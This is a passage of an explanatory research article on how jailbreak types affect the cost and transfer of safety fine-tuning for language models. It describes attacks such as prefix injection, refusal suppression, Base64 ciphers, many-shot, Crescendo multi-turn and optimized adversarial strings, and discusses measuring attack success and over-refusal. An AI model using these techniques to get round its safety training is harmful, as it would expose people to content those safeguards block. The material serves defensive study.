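# How jailbreak type affects the cost and generality of safety fine-tuning

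## What are the main types of jailbreak, and what does safety fine-tuning change?

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches an already capable language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and still answer harmless ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Users were sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media almost as soon as it came out in 2022, and developers have been training against new ones ever since.

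Some jailbreaks set the model's goals against each other, some disguise the request, some build up to it over a long conversation, and some attach a string of characters found by automated search. Whether these differences matter for safety fine-tuning depends partly on what the fine-tuning does to the model.

### How developers build a chat model

In the first stage, pretraining, a developer trains a neural network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The network learns languages, facts and computer code this way. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that it may also learn biases and toxic behaviour. The result is a base model, which continues text and rarely refuses anything.

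Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant by training it on requests and good answers to them. Safety fine-tuning adds harmful requests to that data, often in the same training run, so the two stages differ more in purpose than in method. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, compares saved versions of models from successive stages. The base models almost never refused. The instruction-tuned versions reliably refused harmful requests, but they also refused more harmless ones, a side effect called over-refusal.

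Safety fine-tuning mostly uses three training methods. The simplest, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability that it assigns to each token of the answer. For safety, each pair is a harmful request and a refusal. The supervised stage in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from human labelers. Safety data can be a small part of such a set. *RISA* (2026) describes an earlier project, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, in which a small amount of safety data made models safer, but too much made them refuse safe prompts.

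Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from comparisons between answers. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

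where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. The chat model then writes its own answers to about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores them, and the training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

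Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability that the supervised fine-tuned model assigned to it before this stage. The $\beta$ term penalizes the model for drifting away from that earlier version. The $\gamma$ term rewards it for still predicting pretraining text well, which OpenAI added because scores on standard language tests had dropped. So even this stage trains the model on several objectives at once. Over 96% of the data was in English. Where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

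Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that "maximize reward, minus a charge for drift" has a known best solution, in which $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this round of training. Solving that for the reward gives $s(x,y)$, which stands for $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so $s$ can take the place of $r$ in the reward model's loss:

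$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each training example is a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. For safety, these are typically a refusal and a harmful answer. Every training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

This loss depends only on how the two answers in a pair compare, and it can fall almost to zero while the model's behavior stays the same. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) documents such a case in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. After DPO on pairs it had generated itself, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 harmful requests from outside the training data. The model had a strong tendency to comply and the dataset was small, so the result is better evidence that training metrics can mislead than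 that DPO is ineffective.

The training method also affects the model's internal computations. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models of eight or nine billion parameters using three methods: supervised examples, supervised examples that include reasoning about the safety decision, and a method related to DPO. The examples with reasoning produced a distinct way of computing refusal in all three models. A fair comparison between types of jailbreak therefore has to hold the training method fixed.

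Safety fine-tuning no longer trains models only to refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 with a reward that penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and credits any help that stays within safe limits. A model trained this way may respond safely by giving a partial answer or redirecting the user.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

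Most discussion of jailbreak types goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that safety training fails in two characteristic ways.

One type of jailbreak exploits competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, but a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that the model can refuse only by breaking an instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation. In prefix injection, the prompt asks the model to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in the text the model learned from, so the most likely continuation is then an answer. Another attack, refusal suppression, sets style rules that exclude the usual words of a refusal. Popular role-play prompts,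 which tell the model to act as a character without restrictions, exploit the same conflict through long, detailed instructions.

The other failure is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model understands some forms of input that its safety training did not cover. An attacker can write the request in a cipher or in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. They can also translate it into a language that is rare in the safety data, or disguise or split up the sensitive words. In Wei and colleagues' classification, this category also includes requests for unusual output formats and prompts that bury the harmful request among many unrelated ones.

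*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested the account of competing objectives by altering the attacks and measuring the change in attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It used 32 prompts, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's records of people trying to make a model misbehave. The answers were labelled by hand, and any on-topic answer counted as a success, whatever its quality. Without an attack, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% of the prompts (one prompt). Telling it to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement worked on 22% (seven), compared with 6% (two) when a neutral greeting replaced that phrase. Rules that suppress refusal worked on 25% (eight), and reversing them to encourage apologies and similar language reduced the ASR to 0%.

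These results are from 2023, on models that developers replaced long ago, so the rates are of historical interest. They still provide some evidence about mechanism, though its strength varies. The difference between eight prompts and none is hard to attribute to chance, while the difference between seven and two could be chance. The reversed rules also invite refusal, so neutral rules would have been a fairer control. On Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the injected opening never worked in either version, while the suppressing rules worked on 16% of prompts and the reversed ones on none. Wei and colleagues had no access to these models' weights or training data and called their own confirmation indirect.

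The best evidence for mismatched generalization comes from comparing models. An attack that encoded both the request and the answer in Base64 worked on 34% of the prompts with GPT-4. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer only 3% of the time, and 91% of its responses were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. The attack seems to need an ability that the model has but that safety training did not cover, which is part of why Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not fix either type of failure.

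The same attack shows how a single jailbreak can belong to both types. Encoding both the request and the answer worked on 34% of prompts, compared with 9% for encoding only the request and 6% for encoding only the answer, so disguising the request doesn't fully explain the attack's success. Wei and colleagues took this to mean that the partly written answer influences whether the model refuses, which is the property that an injected opening exploits. The results could also be explained by mismatch on the output side, since safety data presumably contain few refusals in Base64.

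### Attacks that fit the split poorly

Three later kinds of attack are harder still to place.

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. For example, after a list of English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next English word (*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, 2025). *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that, in tests of malicious requests on Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The negative log-probability of a harmful answer fell as a power law, roughly $Cn^{-\alpha}+K$ for $n$ examples, and performance on harmless tasks followed the same kind of law.

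One can describe this attack as a case of competing objectives, because the model's tendency to continue the pattern works against refusal. But the attack appeared to get stronger when Anil and colleagues translated the invented dialogue or relabelled its speakers. They suggested that the altered prompts may lie outside the safety training data, which would make this a case of mismatched generalization.

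Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) introduced Crescendo, in which the attacker opens with an innocuous question on a related topic and then builds step by step on the model's replies, so no single message has to look harmful. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes 537 multi-turn jailbreaks by human attackers, who used a wider mix of tactics, including obfuscation, injected text and reframing of the request. These tactics cover both of the original types.

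Crescendo in its pure form may belong to neither type. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined models' internal states under this attack and found that by the end of the conversation the harmful answer lay closer to the model's representations of benign text than to those of harmful text. This may mean that the model never recognizes the request as harmful, in which case it has no conflict to resolve. The individual messages are also in ordinary language.

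Optimized strings come from a computer search. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, appended a short run of tokens to a harmful request. At each step, the search used the model's gradients to choose candidate substitutions and kept the one that most raised the probability of an affirmative opening. The method obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open model. Strings optimized on open models also succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. The search has the same goal as an injected opening, but it usually produces gibberish, which a safety dataset is unlikely to contain.

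### How later taxonomies redraw the lines

Researchers classify such cases in incompatible ways. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) keeps the two types and puts prompts found by search under competing objectives. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for regions that the safety data cover too thinly, where a small change to the input can make the model's safety behavior fail. They put optimized strings in this category. Their fourth category, for mixed attacks, includes the attacks in *Jailbroken*.

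*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) uses seven families, two of which correspond explicitly to the original types. Its data poisoning family covers attacks that add bad examples or gradually escalating content to the conversation, not tampering with training data. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also has seven types, but several describe how the attacker produces the prompt, for instance with the help of another language model. Another survey titled *SoK* (2025) divides attacks first by the number of turns.

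| Attack | Wei and colleagues | Peláez-González and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening that signals agreement | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization, if the attacker writes it into the answer | Goal conflict | Out of scope, if the attacker writes it into the answer |
| Cipher or rare language | Mismatched generalization | Mismatched generalization | Encoding and obfuscation | Model-specific flaw |
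| Many-shot | Absent | Competing objectives | Data poisoning | Absent |
| Gradual multi-turn | Absent | No category of its own | Data poisoning | Multi-round |
| Optimized string | Absent | Lack of robustness | Separate from the seven families | Use of the model's internal signals |

The disagreement over the agreeable opening is the most awkward for the original split, because that attack was its leading example of competing objectives. The papers differ partly because Wei and colleagues had the attacker ask for the opening, while Peláez-González and colleagues have in mind an attacker who can write it directly into the model's answer. But in both cases the model continues from a beginning that makes refusal unlikely, and it is odd for the cause of failure to depend on the attacker's permissions.

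Real attacks are even harder to sort into types. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. Most conversations received several labels, so the counts for the seven families add up to 2,296. Xu and colleagues handle overlap by assigning each attack to its "dominant" mechanism, which gives every attack a single category but leaves the labeller to judge which mechanism dominates.

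The two-way split has nevertheless lasted. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) still uses it to sort the attacks that different detectors cover. The split is appealing because it classifies attacks by the cause of failure, which should have some bearing on the remedy.

For safety fine-tuning, the question is whether knowing a jailbreak's type helps to predict training cost or transfer. Training cost covers the examples and computation needed to bring an attack's success rate below a chosen level, and the side effects of that training. Transfer is the protection that training against one attack gives against a different one.

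A case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting a model's neurons, offers weak evidence that safety fine-tuning might transfer within a family of attacks. In it, an expert concluded that some families of attack exploit a shared failure pathway inside the model, while rewritten requests exploit a different one. Shared pathways would make such transfer more likely, but this is one expert's reading of one analysis. Better evidence has to come from training experiments, especially ones using attacks that clearly belong to only one of the two types, such as plain refusal suppression or a plain cipher. A result on an attack that belongs to both types could count in favour of either.

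## How do researchers measure what a defence costs and how widely it works?

Training cost and transfer both depend on attack success rates, so anything that distorts the ASR distorts them too.

### One attempt or many

Suppose a researcher tests $n$ harmful requests $q_1,\dots,q_n$, and a judge $J$ returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else. If the model answers each request once, with answer $y_i$, then

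$$\text{ASR}_1=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(q_i,y_i)$$

Most attackers can try again, however. With $k$ attempts per request, the usual rule counts a request as a success if at least one of the $k$ answers is harmful:

$$\text{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t\le k}J(q_i,y_{i,t})$$

When an attacker can retry, the attack success rate is the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. If each of $k$ attempts on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 5% chance per attempt therefore becomes about 64% over 20 attempts. If training cuts the chance per attempt to 1%, the attacker still has an 18% chance over 20 attempts and a 95% chance over 300.

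The formula holds for a single request but can fail for an average over requests. An $\text{ASR}_1$ of 5% could mean that every request has a 5% chance, in which case $\text{ASR}_{20}$ is 64%. It could also mean that one request in 20 always works and the others never do, in which case $\text{ASR}_{20}$ is still 5%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a related example in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They raised the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. The one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the ASR over 49 attempts rose because many requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one.

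Published comparisons have mixed the two measures. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 attack that only varies the model's sampling settings. Its reported attack success rate was 89%, compared with 31% for the optimized strings of Zou and colleagues, but the first rate came from choosing among 392 answers per request and the second from a single answer.

Repeating a harmful request is a strong attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. According to their strictest judge, none succeeded on one attempt, but half succeeded within 100 attempts. An informal reading by hand put the 100-attempt figure at 42%. A defence can therefore look complete in a one-attempt test and still fail often against a user who keeps trying.

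### Defining training cost and transfer

Training cost needs both a target and a limit. Let $\text{ASR}_i(m)$ be the success rate of attack type $i$ after training on $m$ examples of that type, and let $R_i(m)$ be the same model's over-refusal rate. The training cost is

$$C_i(\tau,\rho)=\min\{m:\ \text{ASR}_i(m)\le\tau\ \text{ and }\ R_i(m)\le\rho\}$$

or the fewest examples that bring the attack down to the target $\tau$ while over-refusal stays within the limit $\rho$. Without the limit, a developer could stop every attack cheaply by training the model to refuse everything. For some attacks no amount of training may meet both conditions, and then the cost at that target is infinite.

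Training examples also differ in size. A many-shot prompt may contain hundreds of invented exchanges, so training on one takes far more computation than training on a one-line request. Researchers therefore need to report tokens or computing time as well as the number of examples. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, plot ASR against the number of training examples. This is the most useful format because readers can see from the curve how many examples it takes to reach any target ASR.

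Transfer from type $i$ to type $j$ compares indirect training with direct training:

$$T_{i\to j}=\frac{\text{ASR}_j^{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_j^{\text{after training on }i}}{\text{ASR}_j^{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_j^{\text{after training on }j}}$$

If attack $j$ succeeds 60% of the time before training, 40% after training on examples of type $i$, and 10% after the same amount of training on examples of type $j$, then transfer from $i$ to $j$ is 20/50, or 0.4. A value of 0 means that training on $i$ gave no protection against $j$, and a negative value means that it made $j$ stronger. Transfer in one direction is a poor guide to transfer in the other. When training on $j$ itself barely works, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes erratic, so the raw rates are more informative.

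The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Here is a hypothetical case in which two attacks receive the same training:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR before training | 80% | 20% |
| ASR after training | 8% | 4% |
| Absolute fall | 72 points | 16 points |
| Relative fall | 90% | 80% |
| Meets a 5% target | No | Yes |

Attack A's success rate falls more than B's in both absolute and relative terms, but only B meets the target. The size of the fall better indicates how well a jailbreak type responds to training, while a developer deciding whether to release the model cares about the remaining success rate. Neither attack is under control if the attacker can try 20 times. If every request has the same chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 81% for A, at 8% per attempt, and 56% for B, at 4%.

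A 5% target is also hard to verify with a small test. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues used 50 requests. Even if a jailbreak succeeds on none of them, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A keyword rule is the cheapest way to judge whether a jailbreak worked. It searches each answer for typical refusal phrases and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. Classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard are trained to label answers safe or unsafe. A general-purpose language model can also grade answers against written instructions. Human ratings are the usual standard for checking these three methods, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

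These judges can give very different results, and how they differ depends on the type of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues applied three of them to eight attacks on three small models. Translation into rare languages, a standard case of mismatched generalization, had an ASR of 96.0% by keywords, 62.7% by a classifier and 2.7% by a language model that graded how useful the answers were. It was the most successful attack by the first two measures and the least successful by the third. Of 50 answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. But for an attack that nests the request in layers of fiction, the classifier gave a lower ASR (0%) than the language model (37.3%).

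The grading instructions in that test came from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a published ASR of 43% for translating requests to GPT-4 into Scots Gaelic, and found that the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 harmful requests that have checkable answers and that the major developers' models refuse. A language model decides whether each answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

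$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0, as does a willing answer that is neither specific nor convincing. To turn scores into an attack success rate (ASR), researchers must choose a threshold, often 0.5.

Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword rule overrated answers by 0.48 on average and StrongREJECT by 0.01. The keyword rule also tended to reverse the human ranking of which attacks work best on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a correlation of −0.39 between the two rankings. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.85 for StrongREJECT and 0.82 for a classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench.

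A later audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), tested four judges, including Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier, on 6,642 human-labelled answers from four open models under attack. On average the judges did little better than chance. However, the sample contained only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that most judges get right, so the result describes accuracy on hard cases rather than overall accuracy.

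The same audit corrected ASRs by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack that samples many randomly altered versions of a prompt from the highest ASR to the lowest. An attack that makes thousands of attempts gives the judge thousands of chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. The correction does not account for harmful answers that the judge missed.

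Human raters disagree too. For a dataset called Egida, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had three people label each of 1,000 answers. Excluding uncertain labels, Llama Guard's labels matched the raters' 77.67% of the time, slightly more often than the raters' labels matched one another's (75.48%). Part of the problem must therefore be that people judge harm differently. But a judge whose labels differ from people's on more than a fifth of answers is poorly suited to distinguishing 4% from 8%. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, found that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini made this mistake less often, but its labels matched people's less often overall.

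Judge errors affect training cost in a predictable way. For one attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected ASR as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

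As training drives $\alpha$ towards zero, the measured ASR approaches the judge's false positive rate. If the judge wrongly flags 6% of the harmless answers to one type of attack, the measured ASR for that type will not fall below 5%, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. Researchers would need to check the judge separately for each type, and again after training, since training changes how the model writes. Xu and colleagues have the judge compare the answer with the original request rather than the disguised prompt, which may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

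### The jailbreak tax

Even a careful judge may not know whether instructions for something dangerous would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse questions whose answers are easy to check. They used system prompts or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models refuse biology or mathematics, then applied eight attacks and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they could not fine-tune, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's own safety training produced the refusals. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

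$$\text{JTax}=\frac{\text{BaseUtil}-\text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before anyone trained or told it to refuse. JailUtil is its accuracy under attack on the questions it did not refuse. Excluding refusals separates attacks that often fail to get an answer from attacks that make the answers less accurate.

The largest tax was about 92%, for the PAIR attack on school mathematics. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 94% of those problems, so with this tax it would solve about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy only slightly. On the hardest competition problems, translating the question into another language reduced the model's accuracy by more than 40%. The tax on Claude was smaller, at most 26%, although PAIR got an answer more than 99% of the time.

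The rewriting model may have garbled the questions, although Nikolić and colleagues included a version of PAIR with instructions to leave the question itself unchanged. Garbled questions would also be a problem for a real attacker. Mathematics is an imperfect stand-in for harmful tasks, many of which need recall more than reasoning.

Findings differ on whether the attacks that succeed most often also do the most damage to the model's answers. Souly and colleagues found that they tended to, after testing 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training using a standard knowledge test. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation across their eight. Two attacks with the same ASR can differ greatly in how much they help an attacker, but researchers who use only refusals to measure how much training a defence needs would treat them as equally urgent.

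### Measuring the side effects

Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of them, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten ways a harmless request can look harmful. Some use words that also have a violent meaning, as in killing a computer process, and others ask about historical atrocities or the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 prompts are slightly reworded versions that are harmful. Without these, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

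Röttger and colleagues labelled the answers by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, where the model declines and then helps anyway. Whether a model meets a limit on over-refusal can depend on whether partial refusals count. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate was 38% without partial refusals and about 60% with them. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals mainly to the model being too sensitive to particular words.

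Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing of test prompts because newer models were already answering nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. A lightly restricted language model wrote harmful requests and then rewrote each into five harmless ones. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts judged safe, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts as a check. The paper estimates that just under 2% of the "safe" prompts may be harmful, so a few of the refusals counted as errors may be correct. The hard subset contains prompts that several large models of the time refused, so it may miss mistakes that only newer models make.

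Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, accounts for this by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on risky ones, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0.

Measuring over-refusal also requires a different judge from measuring attack success. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* points out that a harmfulness classifier can miss over-refusal because it labels refusals as safe. Keyword rules are poor at detecting successful attacks, but they are a reasonable choice here because the judge only has to detect whether the model refused.

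Neither benchmark is designed to detect whether a model refuses harmless requests because of their form, which matters a great deal when comparing jailbreak types. XSTest's prompts are single sentences in plain English, so a model that has learned to refuse anything in Base64, or every request to play a character, could still get a perfect score. A limit on over-refusal is only meaningful for a given type of jailbreak if the test includes harmless requests in the same form.

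Researchers use capability tests to check whether the model has become worse at ordinary work. MMLU, a common one, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It can miss changes in how a model writes, so Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues added a version with free-form answers, scored by their word overlap with the correct ones. However, this overlap can fall even when only the style has changed.

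### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Even with good measures, a difference between two jailbreak types may come from how the researcher set up the test. The researcher has to use the same starting model and training method for both types, and five other factors are harder to equalize.

The starting attack success rate (ASR) limits how far a defence can reduce it, so an attack that begins at 20% cannot fall by 72 points. Part of any ASR may also have nothing to do with the attack. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on 160 forbidden questions, and Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions with no attack. Two annotators had checked that each question broke the rules, but Chouldechova and colleagues rechecked them and found many that did not, such as a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers. A better design would use only requests that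 the model refuses without an attack, and would tune the attacks to begin at similar ASRs.

Attack effort is difficult to match because the types work so differently. Chu and colleagues allowed most automated attacks up to 50 changes to the prompt, but tested Base64 encoding in a single form because it has nothing to refine. Allowing each attack the same number of model answers doesn't equalise effort either, since some attacks do most of their computation before the model answers. When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of attempts for two attacks on one model, the rewriting attack went from 32 points ahead of the fictional-scenario attack to 50 points behind it. Comparing curves of ASR against effort is therefore safer than comparing attacks at a single level of effort.

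Researchers should use the same harmful topics for every jailbreak type, with separate requests for training and testing. Egida's test data contains topics and attack styles that are absent from its training data. This makes the test demanding, but a poor result could mean that protection failed to carry over to the new attack, the new topic, or the combination. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to test new attacks on familiar topics and familiar attacks on new topics.

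The amount of training data can differ between jailbreak types without anyone noticing. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues built their DPO pairs from prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from the model. This is an efficient way to find useful examples, but it also means that more of the training data comes from the more successful attacks. A comparison of jailbreak types has to use the same number of examples for each type and mix in the same amount of harmless data.

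The attacker's ability to adapt is probably the hardest to equalize. A string optimized against the original model may fail on the fine-tuned one only because the weights have changed, and a new search might find another that works. Similarly, an attacker whose cipher stops working can switch to a different one in minutes. If a researcher repeats the search after training for one jailbreak type but reuses old prompts for another, the second will look easier to stop. Each attacker needs the same chance to adapt to the trained model, within a stated budget.

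## Why might one type be harder to train against than another?

The training objective itself gives a first prediction about which jailbreaks will be expensive to stop.

### What the objective predicts

As in the derivation of DPO, the best trade-off between reward and drift from the reference model (the model before this round of training) is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

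where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request $x$ in only two ways. It can refuse, for a reward of $r_{\text{refuse}}$, or comply, for a reward of $r_{\text{comply}}$. Dividing one probability by the other cancels $Z(x)$, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{refuse}\mid x)}{\pi(\text{comply}\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{comply}\mid x)}+\frac{\Delta(x)}{\beta},\qquad \Delta(x)=r_{\text{refuse}}-r_{\text{comply}}$$

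The first term on the right is the reference model's tendency to refuse. Training adds the second term, which is the reward gap between refusing and complying, divided by the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

An attack can work on either term. Asking for an opening phrase of agreement makes a refusal an unlikely continuation, which lowers the reference odds. A cipher may leave those odds alone, but if the training data contained no ciphers, the model may have learned little or no gap for them. Some invented numbers show the difference:

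| Request | Reference odds of refusal | Reward gap | Odds of refusal after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1:100 | 9.2β | 100:1 |
| Attack that makes refusal unlikely | 1:10,000 | 9.2β | 1:1 |
| The same attack, after stronger training | 1:10,000 | 13.8β | 100:1 |
| Unfamiliar form, half the gap carries over | 1:100 | 4.6β | 1:1 |
| Unfamiliar form, no gap carries over | 1:100 | 0 | 1:100 |

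For the plain request, training has to multiply the odds of refusal by 10,000, which takes a gap of about 9.2β because the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2. When an attack makes refusal a hundred times less likely before training, training has to multiply the odds by a million, which takes a gap of about 13.8β.

The two types therefore need different remedies. If the problem is low reference odds, teaching a larger gap or reducing β helps. Cutting β by a third, for example, would make a gap of 9.2β equal to 13.8 times the new β without any new examples, but it would also let the model drift further on every other prompt. If the gap is zero, no value of β helps, and the developer has to use either examples of the unfamiliar form or training that carries over to it.

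The table has odds of 1:1 for both kinds of attack, so a researcher can't tell from an ASR of 50% which term an attack has changed. With an open model, they could find out by computing the log-odds of refusal before and after training, since the difference between them is $\Delta/\beta$.

Real training only partly meets the assumptions behind this. The formula describes the best possible model, but training pushes the model towards that solution only on prompts like those in the training data. On other prompts, $\Delta$ depends on how the network generalizes, and the formula can't be used to predict its size. The formula also fits supervised fine-tuning and InstructGPT only loosely, because supervised fine-tuning has no β and OpenAI's objective for InstructGPT had an extra term for pretraining text.

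Attacks may also change both terms at once. A reward model that has learned from people's preference for helpful answers may give a lower score to a refusal that ignores an instruction. An attack based on competing objectives could then shrink the gap as well. An unfamiliar form may lower the reference odds, because refusals in Base64 are presumably rare in the reference model's training text. Real models also have more than two possible answers, and if rewards vary among the harmful ones, a few that the reward model mistakenly rates highly can close much of the gap.

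The biggest limitation of the derivation is that it can't tell us how many examples it takes to teach a reward gap of a given size, and training cost is mostly a measure of that number.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that the penalty for drifting from the reference model is part of the problem. The formula for the trained model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a positive number, so any harmful answer the reference model could give remains possible after training, however unlikely it becomes. They tested an alternative that compares the trained model's behavior on a harmful prompt with the reference model's behavior on a safer version of that prompt, which begins by asking for an ethical response and so makes the reference model more likely to answer safely.

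Applying the change to DPO on a public preference dataset lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on the HarmBench benchmark, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 prompts from AdvBench. The score on a helpfulness test fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The improvement is modest but takes no extra training compute, and it suggests that the reference term matters in practice. However, none of the named attacks centers on ciphers or rare languages, so the experiment doesn't test the formula's prediction that the change helps less with unfamiliar forms.

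### Would larger models fix either failure?

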